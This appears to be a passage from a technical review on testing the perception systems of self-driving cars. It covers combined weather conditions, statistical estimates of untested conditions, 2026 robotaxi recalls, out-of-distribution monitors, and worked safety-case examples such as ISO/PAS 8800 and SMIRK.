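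| Fog density | U3HS: average precision | U3HS: false alarms | P2F: average precision | P2F: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 |
| 0.005 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.01 | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 |
| 0.02 | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 |

Even the lightest fog raised U3HS's false alarms from 26 to 45 per cent. Fog made almost no difference to P2F, whose average precision rose slightly, perhaps because fog hides distant background that might otherwise cause false alarms.

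In the fog tests on ordinary street scenes described earlier, both networks lost about seven points as the fog thickened. Fog therefore affected them about equally in labelling familiar things, but very differently in detecting unfamiliar ones. Even accurate separate tests of fog and unknown obstacles might not have shown a team which network would fail when the two occurred together.

The results also count against the researchers' argument, mentioned earlier, that light fog matters less because it barely differs from the training data. The lightest fog in this test was the hardest to tell from clear weather, and it caused more false alarms in U3HS than either thicker fog. A system that warned of unusual weather would probably have missed the lightest fog.

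There is much less evidence on pairs of natural conditions, such as rain and darkness. One reason, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), is that images with several difficult conditions at once can be hard to obtain. The work proposes learning a separate model of each change, such as one that alters brightness and one that alters contrast, and applying them in sequence to create training images of the combination.

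The same method could supply test images, but it would miss effects that arise only when both conditions are present. On a wet road at night, headlights produce long, bright reflections that do not appear on a wet road by day or a dry road at night. A program that darkens a rainy daytime picture would not add them. For pairs like this, a few dozen independent real scenes are more useful than thousands of composed ones, because they can at least show whether the detector does far worse than its separate scores for rain and darkness would predict.

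## What can be said about conditions nobody has listed?

A detector can pass every test its developers thought of and still meet conditions on the road that nobody has named or tested. Let $u$ be the share of use that falls under such unlisted conditions, $p$ the failure rate under listed conditions (weighted as they occur in use), and $q$ the failure rate under unlisted ones. The field failure rate is $(1-u)p + uq$. Nobody knows $q$, except that it lies between 0 and 1, so

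$$(1-u)\,p \;\le\; \text{field failure rate} \;\le\; (1-u)\,p + u.$$

Suppose that one scene in ten thousand is unlisted and the target is one failure in a million scenes. If the model never fails under listed conditions, its field failure rate is somewhere between zero and one in ten thousand. The upper end is a hundred times the target, and more tests on listed conditions can't lower it, because $p$ is already zero. Those tests therefore can't establish that the model meets the target. They can establish that it misses the target if $(1-u)p$ alone exceeds it, however well the model handles unlisted conditions.

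The upper end assumes that the model fails in every unlisted scene, which is surely too pessimistic. A new kind of sculpture beside the road needn't stop a detector from finding pedestrians. The model can meet the target only if it fails in at most 1 per cent of unlisted scenes. Robustness sometimes carries over to new conditions, but the experiments in the previous section give no percentage that a team could use for $q$.

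A team could in principle measure $q$. By the rule of $3/n$, it would need about 300 independent unlisted scenes without a failure to show that $q$ is below 1 per cent. If one scene in ten thousand is unlisted, the team would have to record about three million random scenes to find those 300. Testing the model directly on random scenes, with no list, also takes about three million scenes without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a million. Measuring $q$ separately therefore saves no driving, though it would save a lot of labelling if the team could easily pick out the unlisted scenes.

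Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the terminology of industry safety standards emphasises specifically identified hazards, which leaves out $u$. ISO 21448 is a partial exception, since its area 3 covers hazardous scenarios nobody yet knows of.

### Estimating the unlisted share

Random recordings contain some information about what they lack. Alan Turing found a way to extract it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. A team draws $n$ scenes at random from normal use, sorts them into types, and counts the types that appear exactly once. If there are $N_1$ of these, the Good–Turing estimate of the share of use that belongs to types absent from the sample is

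$$\hat u = \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If a team has recorded 10,000 scenes and 20 types appear only once, the chance that the next scene will be of an unrecorded type is about 0.2 per cent. Each of those 20 scenes would have been of a new type to a team that had recorded only the other 9,999, and the same is true of no other scene in the sample. The next scene is in almost the same position, so its chance of being of a new type is about 20 in 10,000. The estimate is rough, because a count of 20 easily varies by four or five through chance alone.

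A list that also draws on hazard analysis will cover some types that are missing from the sample, so its $u$ should be smaller. The team can check this by freezing the list, recording new random scenes and counting those that fit no entry. Five such scenes in 10,000 would give an estimate of 0.05 per cent for $u$. If there were none, the 95 per cent upper bound would be 0.03 per cent, which is still 300 times a target of one in a million.

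An enriched test set can't provide this estimate. If a team stages 50 examples of each of 200 conditions, it has 10,000 scenes and no type seen only once, so the formula gives zero. If it instead finds one image for each of 117 hazards, the formula gives 100 per cent. Both figures depend on how the team built its set, not on how often the conditions occur on the road.

The estimate can go wrong in a similar way with random recordings if the team counts frames. A deer that stays in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames at ten frames per second, so it no longer counts as a type seen once. In continuous video, almost every type appears many times and the estimate drops to nearly zero. The team should count separate encounters instead. It also has to sample all of normal use, because it can't tell from summer recordings how much winter would add.

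A harder problem is deciding what counts as a type. The same 10,000 scenes can give almost any answer:

| How the team sorts the scenes | Types seen once | Estimated $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Good or poor visibility | 0 | 0% |
| Named conditions, such as heavy fog at night | 20 | 0.2% |
| Exact position of every object | 10,000 | 100% |

The coarse division doesn't make the model any safer. "Poor visibility" groups fog with smoke, so a miss rate measured in fog also has to stand for smoke, and $p$ becomes less trustworthy as $u$ shrinks. With very fine types, $p$ would be reliable, but nearly all use would fall outside the listed types. Ideally, the model would behave the same way throughout each type. People can't judge that by eye, as shown by the networks that coped with one kind of noise but failed on another that looks much the same.

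### How much driving makes a list complete?

The coupon collector's problem is the question of how many random draws it takes to get at least one of every kind of coupon. Hauer and colleagues applied it to driving scenes in 2019. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies Hauer's method to recordings of German motorways.

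1. Sort the recorded scenes into categories, and treat each category's share of the scenes as its probability.
2. Add an imaginary category with a small probability $p_{\text{new}}$, to stand for something not yet seen, and scale the others down to make room.
3. Draw scenes at random until every category has come up, including the imaginary one, and note the number of draws.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the number of draws that was enough in 95 per cent of the runs.

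When the imaginary category is by far the rarest, the number of draws needed depends almost entirely on its probability, $p_{\text{new}}$. By the rule of $3/n$, about $3/p_{\text{new}}$ draws are enough. For a category that occurs once in a thousand scenes, Hauer and colleagues needed 2,991 scenes with 15 artificial categories and 3,001 with 45. They concluded that the number of categories doesn't matter.

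Roßberg and colleagues found that it can matter a great deal. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories, and calculated how many scenes a complete dataset would need.

| Categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

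The first column jumps because some known categories are rarer than the imaginary one. A category with one scene among 9,841 would need about 29,500 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing, close to the figure for 128 categories. The 9,841 scenes are therefore more than enough for 64 categories but less than a third of what is needed for 128. Roßberg and colleagues say there is no reliable way yet to choose the number of categories.

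The figures are approximate, because a full calculation would have taken trillions of simulated runs and the researchers stopped at 100,000. A more basic problem is that the shares are not those of real traffic, because the researchers had balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and driving straight on were about equally common. The scenes also contain only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so nobody could tell from them, however many there were, that smoke was missing.

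Even with perfect data, the method limits how common any one missing type can be, but not how common the missing types are in total. Suppose 10,000 unlisted types each occur once in a million scenes, so that together they make up 1 per cent of use. A team with 30,000 random scenes would very probably have met any given type that occurs at least once in 10,000 scenes, but it would have met only about 300 of the 10,000 unlisted types. About 290 of those would appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be close to the true 1 per cent. Good–Turing is therefore the better guide to $u$, while the coupon-collector calculation is more useful for planning how much to record.

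### Can developers fix surprises one at a time?

A team can fix each surprise when it turns up, but how quickly this lowers the risk depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Koopman (2018) illustrated this at a NASA workshop with two invented examples. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developers fix whatever they find in a billion miles of testing.

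In the first example, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, the developers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Testers see only 1 per cent of them, and after the developers fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

If surprise $i$ occurs at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per mile, and developers fix it for good the first time they see it, the expected rate of surprises after $t$ miles is

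$$R(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

For Koopman's two examples, this gives the following share of the original rate:

| Miles driven | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | Under 0.01% | 99% |
| 10 billion | Practically 0 | 90% |
| 100 billion | Practically 0 | 37% |

The second example has a heavy tail, meaning that a great many events, each very unlikely, together account for much of the risk. Koopman rightly put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, because the examples are arithmetic, not measurements.

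A company could get some idea of which example its own cars resemble by logging every surprise, including repeats. After a billion miles, almost no kind of surprise in the first example would have occurred exactly once. In the second, about 990 kinds would have, and the Good–Turing estimate of further surprises from kinds not yet seen would be 0.99 per million miles, which is correct. The company would again need a consistent way to decide whether two surprises are of the same kind.

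Supporters of iterative discovery can look for unexpected conditions before vehicles meet them on the road. Kodiak, a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a risk assessment in which missing evidence counts against the system, which gives engineers a reason to test scenarios they have barely explored. The company agrees that brute force would take an infeasible number of tests, but it hopes to find rare cases faster than it would by driving.

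How much risk testing removes also depends on how far each fix carries over to similar conditions. Suppose that in the second example each fix also works for 49 similar kinds of surprise. The surprises then form 2,000 groups, each of which turns up once in two billion miles, and a billion miles of testing removes 39 per cent of the risk instead of 1 per cent. Someone who expects retraining to generalise will be much more hopeful than someone who expects each fix to work for only one kind. The transfer experiments support both expectations, depending on the condition.

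In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman leans towards the second. Many of his cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign looks like a construction worker holding up a stop sign, but a car should move off after stopping at the fixed sign and stay put for the worker. A decent training set would contain every element of both scenes. The world also keeps changing, so new kinds of surprise appear while developers are fixing the old ones.

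His other objection is that a fix may not work. Waymo's cars had been stopping for school buses and then moving off while the red lights were still flashing. The company described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and updated the software. But according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 after numerous further incidents, most of them since the update. Failed fixes weaken the optimistic case less if there are few kinds of surprise, because developers who meet each kind ten times can try again.

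Koopman asks whether developers can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, and answers "perhaps", but not for at least a decade. That forecast is much less certain than the arithmetic, because nobody has measured how heavy the tail is. The arithmetic does show that a large number of test miles isn't reassuring in itself.

### What failed in the recalls of 2026?

Recall filings show what kinds of conditions cause trouble in practice. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, encountered heavy smoke in Las Vegas (The Next Web, *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*). The smoke hid a fire scene that the emergency crew had not marked off with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a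 remote operator. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled the software in all 105 vehicles in July.

Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which points at least partly to perception. Smoke was already a listed condition, because the company described its update as an enhancement of an existing ability to detect it. The industry also knew about emergency scenes. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the head of the regulator had written to robotaxi companies about several cars that drove into such scenes. The combination of thick smoke and a fire scene without cones may have been new. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, so it would count as a type seen once.

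Waymo's trouble with roadworks was different because it recurred. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo decided on a recall in June, updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

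Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that the company released an update on 6 November to reduce such cases. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

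Construction zones were a known condition that Waymo had not solved. It is less clear which part of the system was at fault. In a July filing on the first of these recalls, Waymo said its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Misjudging priorities would be a planning error, which a perfect perception model could not have prevented.

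Two other Waymo recalls of the year help to separate the parts:

| Case | Was the condition known? | What failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke at a fire scene (Zoox) | Smoke was; the combination may not have been | Detection and response |
| Freeway construction zones (Waymo, April and May) | Yes | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Closed freeway lanes (Waymo, October and November) | Yes, and the subject of an earlier recall | Recognition and avoidance |
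| Flooded road (Waymo, April) | Yes | Response |
| Police officer directing traffic (Waymo) | Yes | Behaviour once something hid the officer |

The flood is the clearest case. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on into it. The detection would have passed a perception test. In the last case, the car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed.

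The incident that comes closest to an unlisted condition involved a Waymo that tried to pass a rolling roadblock, where highway patrol cars weave across all lanes to slow the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by one after moving to California, but slowing down anyway. Californian drivers know the manoeuvre well, so a developer who asked them could have listed it.

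Someone could have named the condition behind each of these cases in advance. But the cases are poor evidence that unlisted conditions are unimportant, because a company has to name a defect to file a recall, and almost any condition sounds familiar once someone has summed it up in a phrase like "heavy smoke". The recurring failures do show that $p$, the failure rate on listed conditions, can still be a problem after years of testing and an attempted repair.

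The distance driven puts the recalls in context. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious or worse injuries, the reduction was 95 per cent. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

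Unlike any test set, a record of this kind includes unlisted conditions, as often as the cars met them. But it covers the whole vehicle, not the perception model alone, and only the places and roads where the cars drove. Waymo used human benchmarks for surface streets in an earlier version of its comparison, so the record may be a poor guide to freeways, where the closed-lane cases happened. It can't rule out very rare disasters, because a kind of crash that has never happened in 270 million miles could still have a true rate of one per 90 million miles. Crash statistics also leave out cars that enter a closed lane without hitting anyone.

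### Noticing an unfamiliar input on the road

Even if nobody can list every condition in advance, the car might be able to detect unfamiliar ones. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) named such detection as a requirement for autonomous vehicles, alongside robustness to novelty. A monitor, such as the density estimate described earlier, runs beside the perception model and raises an alarm when the input looks too unlike the training data. The car can then slow down, stop or request human help.

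Suppose that the monitor flags a share $d$ of unlisted scenes, and that the car avoids failure in a share $s$ of those. The upper limit on the field failure rate becomes

$$(1-u)\,p + u\,(1 - ds).$$

If $u$ is one in ten thousand, the target is one in a million and there are no failures under listed conditions, $ds$ must be at least 99 per cent. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of unlisted scenes and the car handles 99 per cent of those alarms safely, $ds$ is about 98 per cent and the limit is about twice the target.

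Measured performance falls well short of that for subtle changes. Schmidt and colleagues' density estimate did only somewhat better than guessing on the lightest artificial fog, even though that fog was enough to disrupt one network's detection of unknown obstacles. Unfamiliar objects in a familiar scene are also difficult, because even the better network in that test wrongly flagged about one in six normal pixels in clear weather.

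False alarms are a bigger problem when unlisted scenes are rare. A monitor might flag 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and only 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If 20 scenes in 10,000 are unfamiliar, it would flag 19 of them along with 499 ordinary scenes, so fewer than 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar scenes.

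A deeper difficulty with $d$ is that the team measures it on conditions it chose. The team leaves some conditions, perhaps smoke and floods, out of training and checks whether the monitor flags them. This doesn't show whether the monitor would do equally well on conditions nobody thought of, which is the same problem the monitor was meant to address for the perception model. Random field data would help here too. The team could inspect all the flagged scenes and a random sample of the rest, and weight the two groups as in a stratified estimate.

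An alarm is also useful only if a sensible response follows. Koopman considers remote assistants essential for robotaxis, but he thinks getting a car to request help at the right time is far from solved, because trained models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. An assistant may then need tens of seconds to understand the scene. At 100 km/h a car travels more than 500 metres in 20 seconds, so it has to reach a safe state by itself first. A power cut could also make many cars request help at once.

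On the flooded road, the car recognised the danger but drove on because it lacked the right response. Waymo's June update included a more cautious response to doubt, in which the car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping, so a fleet can tolerate more false alarms and set the monitor to a more sensitive threshold. On a freeway, however, a car that brakes for no visible reason is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

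## How is this evidence used in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a perception model, the argument usually starts from something the vehicle must do, such as stop at stop signs. Engineers translate this into a requirement on the model, collect data to test it, and offer the test result as evidence. Even an accurate result can give little support to the claim that the vehicle will stop if the requirement is poorly chosen or the data don't match it. Two published examples are detailed enough for an outsider to check each step.

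### From missed stop signs to a test score

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a stop-sign detector through development. BSI, the British standards body, published the guide to illustrate how a team might apply ISO/PAS 8800. The guide leaves out some of the specification's requirements.

The analysis starts with the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then consider how many signs the vehicle will pass, how many frames the camera delivers, how many detections the decision software needs, and how far the vehicle travels while braking. They arrive at three safety requirements for the model:

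- It must detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none with a probability above 99 per cent per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins replaces all three with a single score. The model's mean average precision in detecting stop signs must be at least 0.90, and it must stay there over the following ranges:

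| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 degrees |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign obscured | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The development set has about 52,000 images of German roads with 43 types of sign, although the vehicle is meant for the United Kingdom. The team removes signs that don't apply there. But British traffic drives on the left, so the signs that matter most will often appear on the other side of the picture. The set also lacks enough images of heavy rain. The team fills gaps with artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

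People who took no part in development put together a separate verification set. They add images at the extremes of the ranges. After talking to domain experts, they also add combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Where they can't get a real image, they alter an existing one. Choosing images this way avoids the bias of a test set made from the model's own failures.

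Fog is especially difficult for this vehicle's sensors, so Hawkins wants evidence that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The team adds more and more artificial haze to the images to find the level at which the model fails. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

That result supports neither the comparison with drivers nor the requirement for high fog. The guide includes no human score, and it doesn't relate a haze level of 0.5 to a visibility in metres or to its own categories of low, medium and high fog. The haze is also artificial, and in the comparison of segmentation networks described earlier, scores on artificial fog predicted scores on real fog poorly. A set of real foggy scenes with measured visibility would help relate scores to visibility and reduce the reliance on artificial haze.

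If the model then failed in thick fog, the team could renegotiate its requirements. Hawkins gives the example of requiring the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The safety case would then need evidence that the car can detect when fog exceeds that level.

### Does a score of 0.90 deliver the 95 per cent?

Average precision summarises how a detector performs at every possible confidence threshold. As testers lower the threshold, the detector finds more signs (higher recall) but usually raises more false alarms (lower precision). If $P(R)$ is the precision at recall $R$, and $R_{\max}$ the highest recall the detector reaches, then

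$$AP = \int_0^{R_{\max}} P(R)\,dR \;\le\; R_{\max}.$$

A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes the test but misses signs in 10 per cent of frames, twice what the safety requirement allows. The threshold of 0.90 is therefore too low to guarantee detection in the required 95 per cent of frames.

Raising the score to 0.95 would help only partly. Precision can't exceed 1, so a score of 0.95 means the detector finds at least 95 per cent of signs at some threshold. But the car runs at one fixed threshold, which may be stricter because the most permissive one produces too many false alarms.

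A detector can also meet the safety requirements but fail the test. This could happen if it finds 95 per cent of signs and raises a false alarm in 0.9 per cent of frames without a sign, but gives its false alarms confidence scores as high as those of its correct detections.

| Test set of 10,000 frames | Signs found | False alarms | Precision | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in 1% of frames | 95 of 100 | 89 | 52% | About 0.49 |
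| Sign in 50% of frames | 4,750 of 5,000 | 45 | 99% | About 0.94 |

The same detector can pass or fail depending on how many stop signs the team puts in the test set. An enriched set usually contains many more stop signs than ordinary driving does, so the detector's score tends to look better on it.

The score is an even weaker check on position. It uses intersection over union, which measures how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. Hawkins proposes to show that any box scored as an error also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But the safety case needs the converse, that any sign more than 1.2 metres out of place is scored as an error. At the common overlap threshold of 0.5, a box with half the true area can still count as correct. If the car judged distance by the size of that box, it would place a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres.

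As with pedestrians earlier, counting frames hides how the misses cluster. A detector that finds 19 of 20 stop signs in every frame where they appear, and never detects the twentieth, is right in about 95 per cent of frames. But it misses one stop sign in 20, and the analysis began with a limit on missed signs.

It would be simpler to report recall and false alarms at the threshold the car uses, and to count the signs the model never detects as the car approaches them. Average precision would still be useful for comparing candidate models during development.

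### How many images would the feature table need?

The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The guide requires data for each "viable" combination but does not specify how many images. Some combinations may be impossible, perhaps including strong glare in thick fog.

If all 1,728 combinations were viable, a team would need 518,400 images to test each one on 300 independent scenes, enough to bound the miss rate at 1 per cent if the model missed nothing. The safety requirement allows a miss rate of 5 per cent, which needs only 59 scenes per combination without a miss, but that is still 101,952 images. The German collection averages about 1,200 images per type of sign, which is fewer than one stop sign per combination.

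Testing every pair of values instead would cut the minimum to 4,800 scenes, because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs and each pair needs 300 scenes. But a test of pairs might leave out an obscured sign in fog and low light, the guide's example of a hard combination, because it involves three features. Adding the combinations that experts worry about is a reasonable compromise, as long as the safety case includes claims of success only for those combinations.

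The team must also decide whether the 0.90 applies to each combination or to all of them together. High fog with a half-obscured sign accounts for one twelfth of the combinations. A model that missed every stop sign in these and was perfect in the others would score about 0.92 on a set with equal numbers of each combination.

### SMIRK: a complete safety case in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case, and the results behind it, for a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. The team, from Swedish research and industry, also releases the software and data, and warns that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle.

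SMIRK's radar looks for objects less than four seconds from a collision. The YOLOv5 detector then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and a second network checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. If the object passes both checks and a final plausibility test, the car brakes at full power.

The team deals with difficult conditions mainly by excluding them. SMIRK's operational design domain consists of single-lane country roads on clear days, with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Even this narrow system needed 34 items of evidence and argument. The data requirements fall into four groups:

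| The data must be | Examples |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Roads within the design domain, seen from the car's camera position |
| Complete | Distances from 10 to 100 metres, all viewing angles, speeds from standing to 15 km/h, some people only partly visible |
| Balanced | Both sexes, adults and children |
| Accurate | Boxes that contain the whole person and are at most 10% too large in any dimension |

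The team generated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with five geometric shapes, which stand in for objects that should not trigger braking. The team used three of the figures only for development and two only for internal tests. The other three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) appeared only in the verification data. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the final test on that data.

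The table shows the percentage of pedestrian images in which the system found the person. The last column includes the check for unfamiliar inputs.

| Slice of the verification data | Images | YOLOv5 alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,884 | 97.9 | 96.5 |
| Within 50 metres | 92,028 | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| 50 to 80 metres | 65,330 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Running | 58,267 | 98.7 | 96.7 |
| Walking | 149,617 | 97.6 | 96.5 |
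| Partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| Men | 69,292 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| Women | 69,291 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Children | 69,301 | 93.9 | 93.6 |

SMIRK must detect at least 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss at most 7 per cent within 50 metres. It meets both limits overall, although it misses 22 per cent of the people who are partly outside the image. They make up only 0.5 per cent of the images, so they hardly affect the total. Borg and colleagues record this weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour so that designers of other vehicle systems can allow for it. The log also covers children, whom SMIRK misses mostly beyond 80 metres; it detects 99.4 per cent of those who are closer.

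The slices are less informative than their size suggests. "Men" contains a single figure, the construction worker, so a low score could be due to his clothes. The verification data contain only three examples to support a claim about people whose appearance is new to the model, regardless of how many images the simulator generates of each.

### What the check for unfamiliar inputs cost

SMIRK must produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. YOLOv5 alone did not meet this limit. It produced 4.2 per 1,000 in the internal test, many of them cones and spheres detected as people, and 2.1 per 1,000 in the verification test. About half of the false detections in the verification test were pyramids. Most of the others were children whose bounding boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been correct.

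The team therefore added an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. With this check, SMIRK rejected every geometric shape and met the limit easily, but it also rejected real pedestrians.

| Verification data, within 80 metres | YOLOv5 alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
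| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The check thus added about nine misses to SMIRK's results for every false detection it removed. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, whose miss rate rose from 0.08 to 3.8 per cent. YOLOv5 had recognised the worker almost every time, but the check discarded some of those detections as unfamiliar. None of the three figures in the development data wore work clothes. All the extra misses were within 50 metres.

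The 3.8 per cent figure could understate the effect on braking. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it never checks that object again, so a single bad frame could stop it from braking for that person. In whole-system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in 25 slightly altered copies. Only four of the original scenarios involved the construction worker, which is too few to rule out an occasional failure.

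Whether it is acceptable to miss more pedestrians in return for less false braking depends on whether a human is driving. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but has no chance to counteract sudden, needless braking. That is a good reason to accept extra misses in a driver-assistance system, but it doesn't apply to a robotaxi, which has no driver to brake.

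Because the project published so much, readers can also check the arithmetic, and two results don't hold up:

- One requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in more than one of five consecutive frames in at most 1 per cent of sequences. The results apply a limit of 3 per cent instead. With the check for unfamiliar inputs, the measured figure was 2.3 per cent, which passes the second limit and fails the first.
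- The 25 pedestrian scenarios are meant to cover every pair of test conditions. Six appearances and five walking directions already make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios can't cover them all. In only one does the pedestrian move straight towards the car. SMIRK braked, but the car hit the pedestrian at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second.

The simulator limits the evidence further. Its scenes contain only scripted objects, so they included none of the bins, dogs and posters that the model might mistake for pedestrians on a real street. Borg and colleagues regard this lack of variety in negative examples as a main lesson of the project. All pedestrians also had the same radar signature, and all shapes shared a different, simpler one.

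An early version of the autoencoder examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not pick out the geometric shapes. The final version examines only the area around a detected object, so it is probably worse at detecting when the car has left the clear daytime conditions on which the whole safety case depends.

### What standards and guidance ask for

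Both examples follow Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that Hawkins and others at the University of York published in 2021. As Borg and colleagues describe it, AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, then assuring the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Hard and rare cases are covered mainly by the robustness requirements and the requirement that the data be complete. Teams keep development, internal test and verification data separate, and the verification data must not influence training.

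Under ISO 21448, developers address known hazardous scenarios through verification and unknown ones through validation. During validation, they add any new scenarios they find to the known ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter others. A test set enriched with hard and rare cases suits verification, but the estimate requires a random sample of normal use.

The most specific rules for road vehicles are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the official title of ISO/PAS 8800. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and devotes one clause to data and another to testing. According to the summary by Hawkins, developers must:

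- analyse how gaps in a dataset could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures
- trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement
- give every test case a pass or fail criterion
- derive test cases with a suitable mix of methods, such as testing at the limits of a range and guessing likely errors from experience
- report any part of the input space in which the model does not meet its requirements.

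The specification does not define how much evidence is enough, so each project has to make its own argument. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk.

A team can therefore follow the prescribed methods and still test the wrong thing. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a dataset limited to pedestrians who are at most 70 per cent hidden. The team tests the limit by checking that examples at 69.9 and 70 per cent are accepted and one at 70.1 is rejected. This confirms that the dataset meets the limit, but the model might still miss everyone who is 70 per cent hidden. The limit also excludes people who are 80 per cent hidden, so the safety case has to explain elsewhere how the car deals with them.

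The paper's example of error guessing is closer to a test of the model. Engineers know that vision systems sometimes mistake shadows for obstacles, so they collect or create images in which that could happen.

The rules for road vehicles are still changing. ISO lists the 2024 specification as due for revision, but in March 2026 it abandoned a proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. Work began in June 2026 on two technical reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could be more important for test sets. Also in June 2026, the German standards body DIN published *Artificial intelligence*, which sets general requirements for test data in any industry. It has sections on edge and corner cases, on representativeness and on keeping test data separate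 from development.

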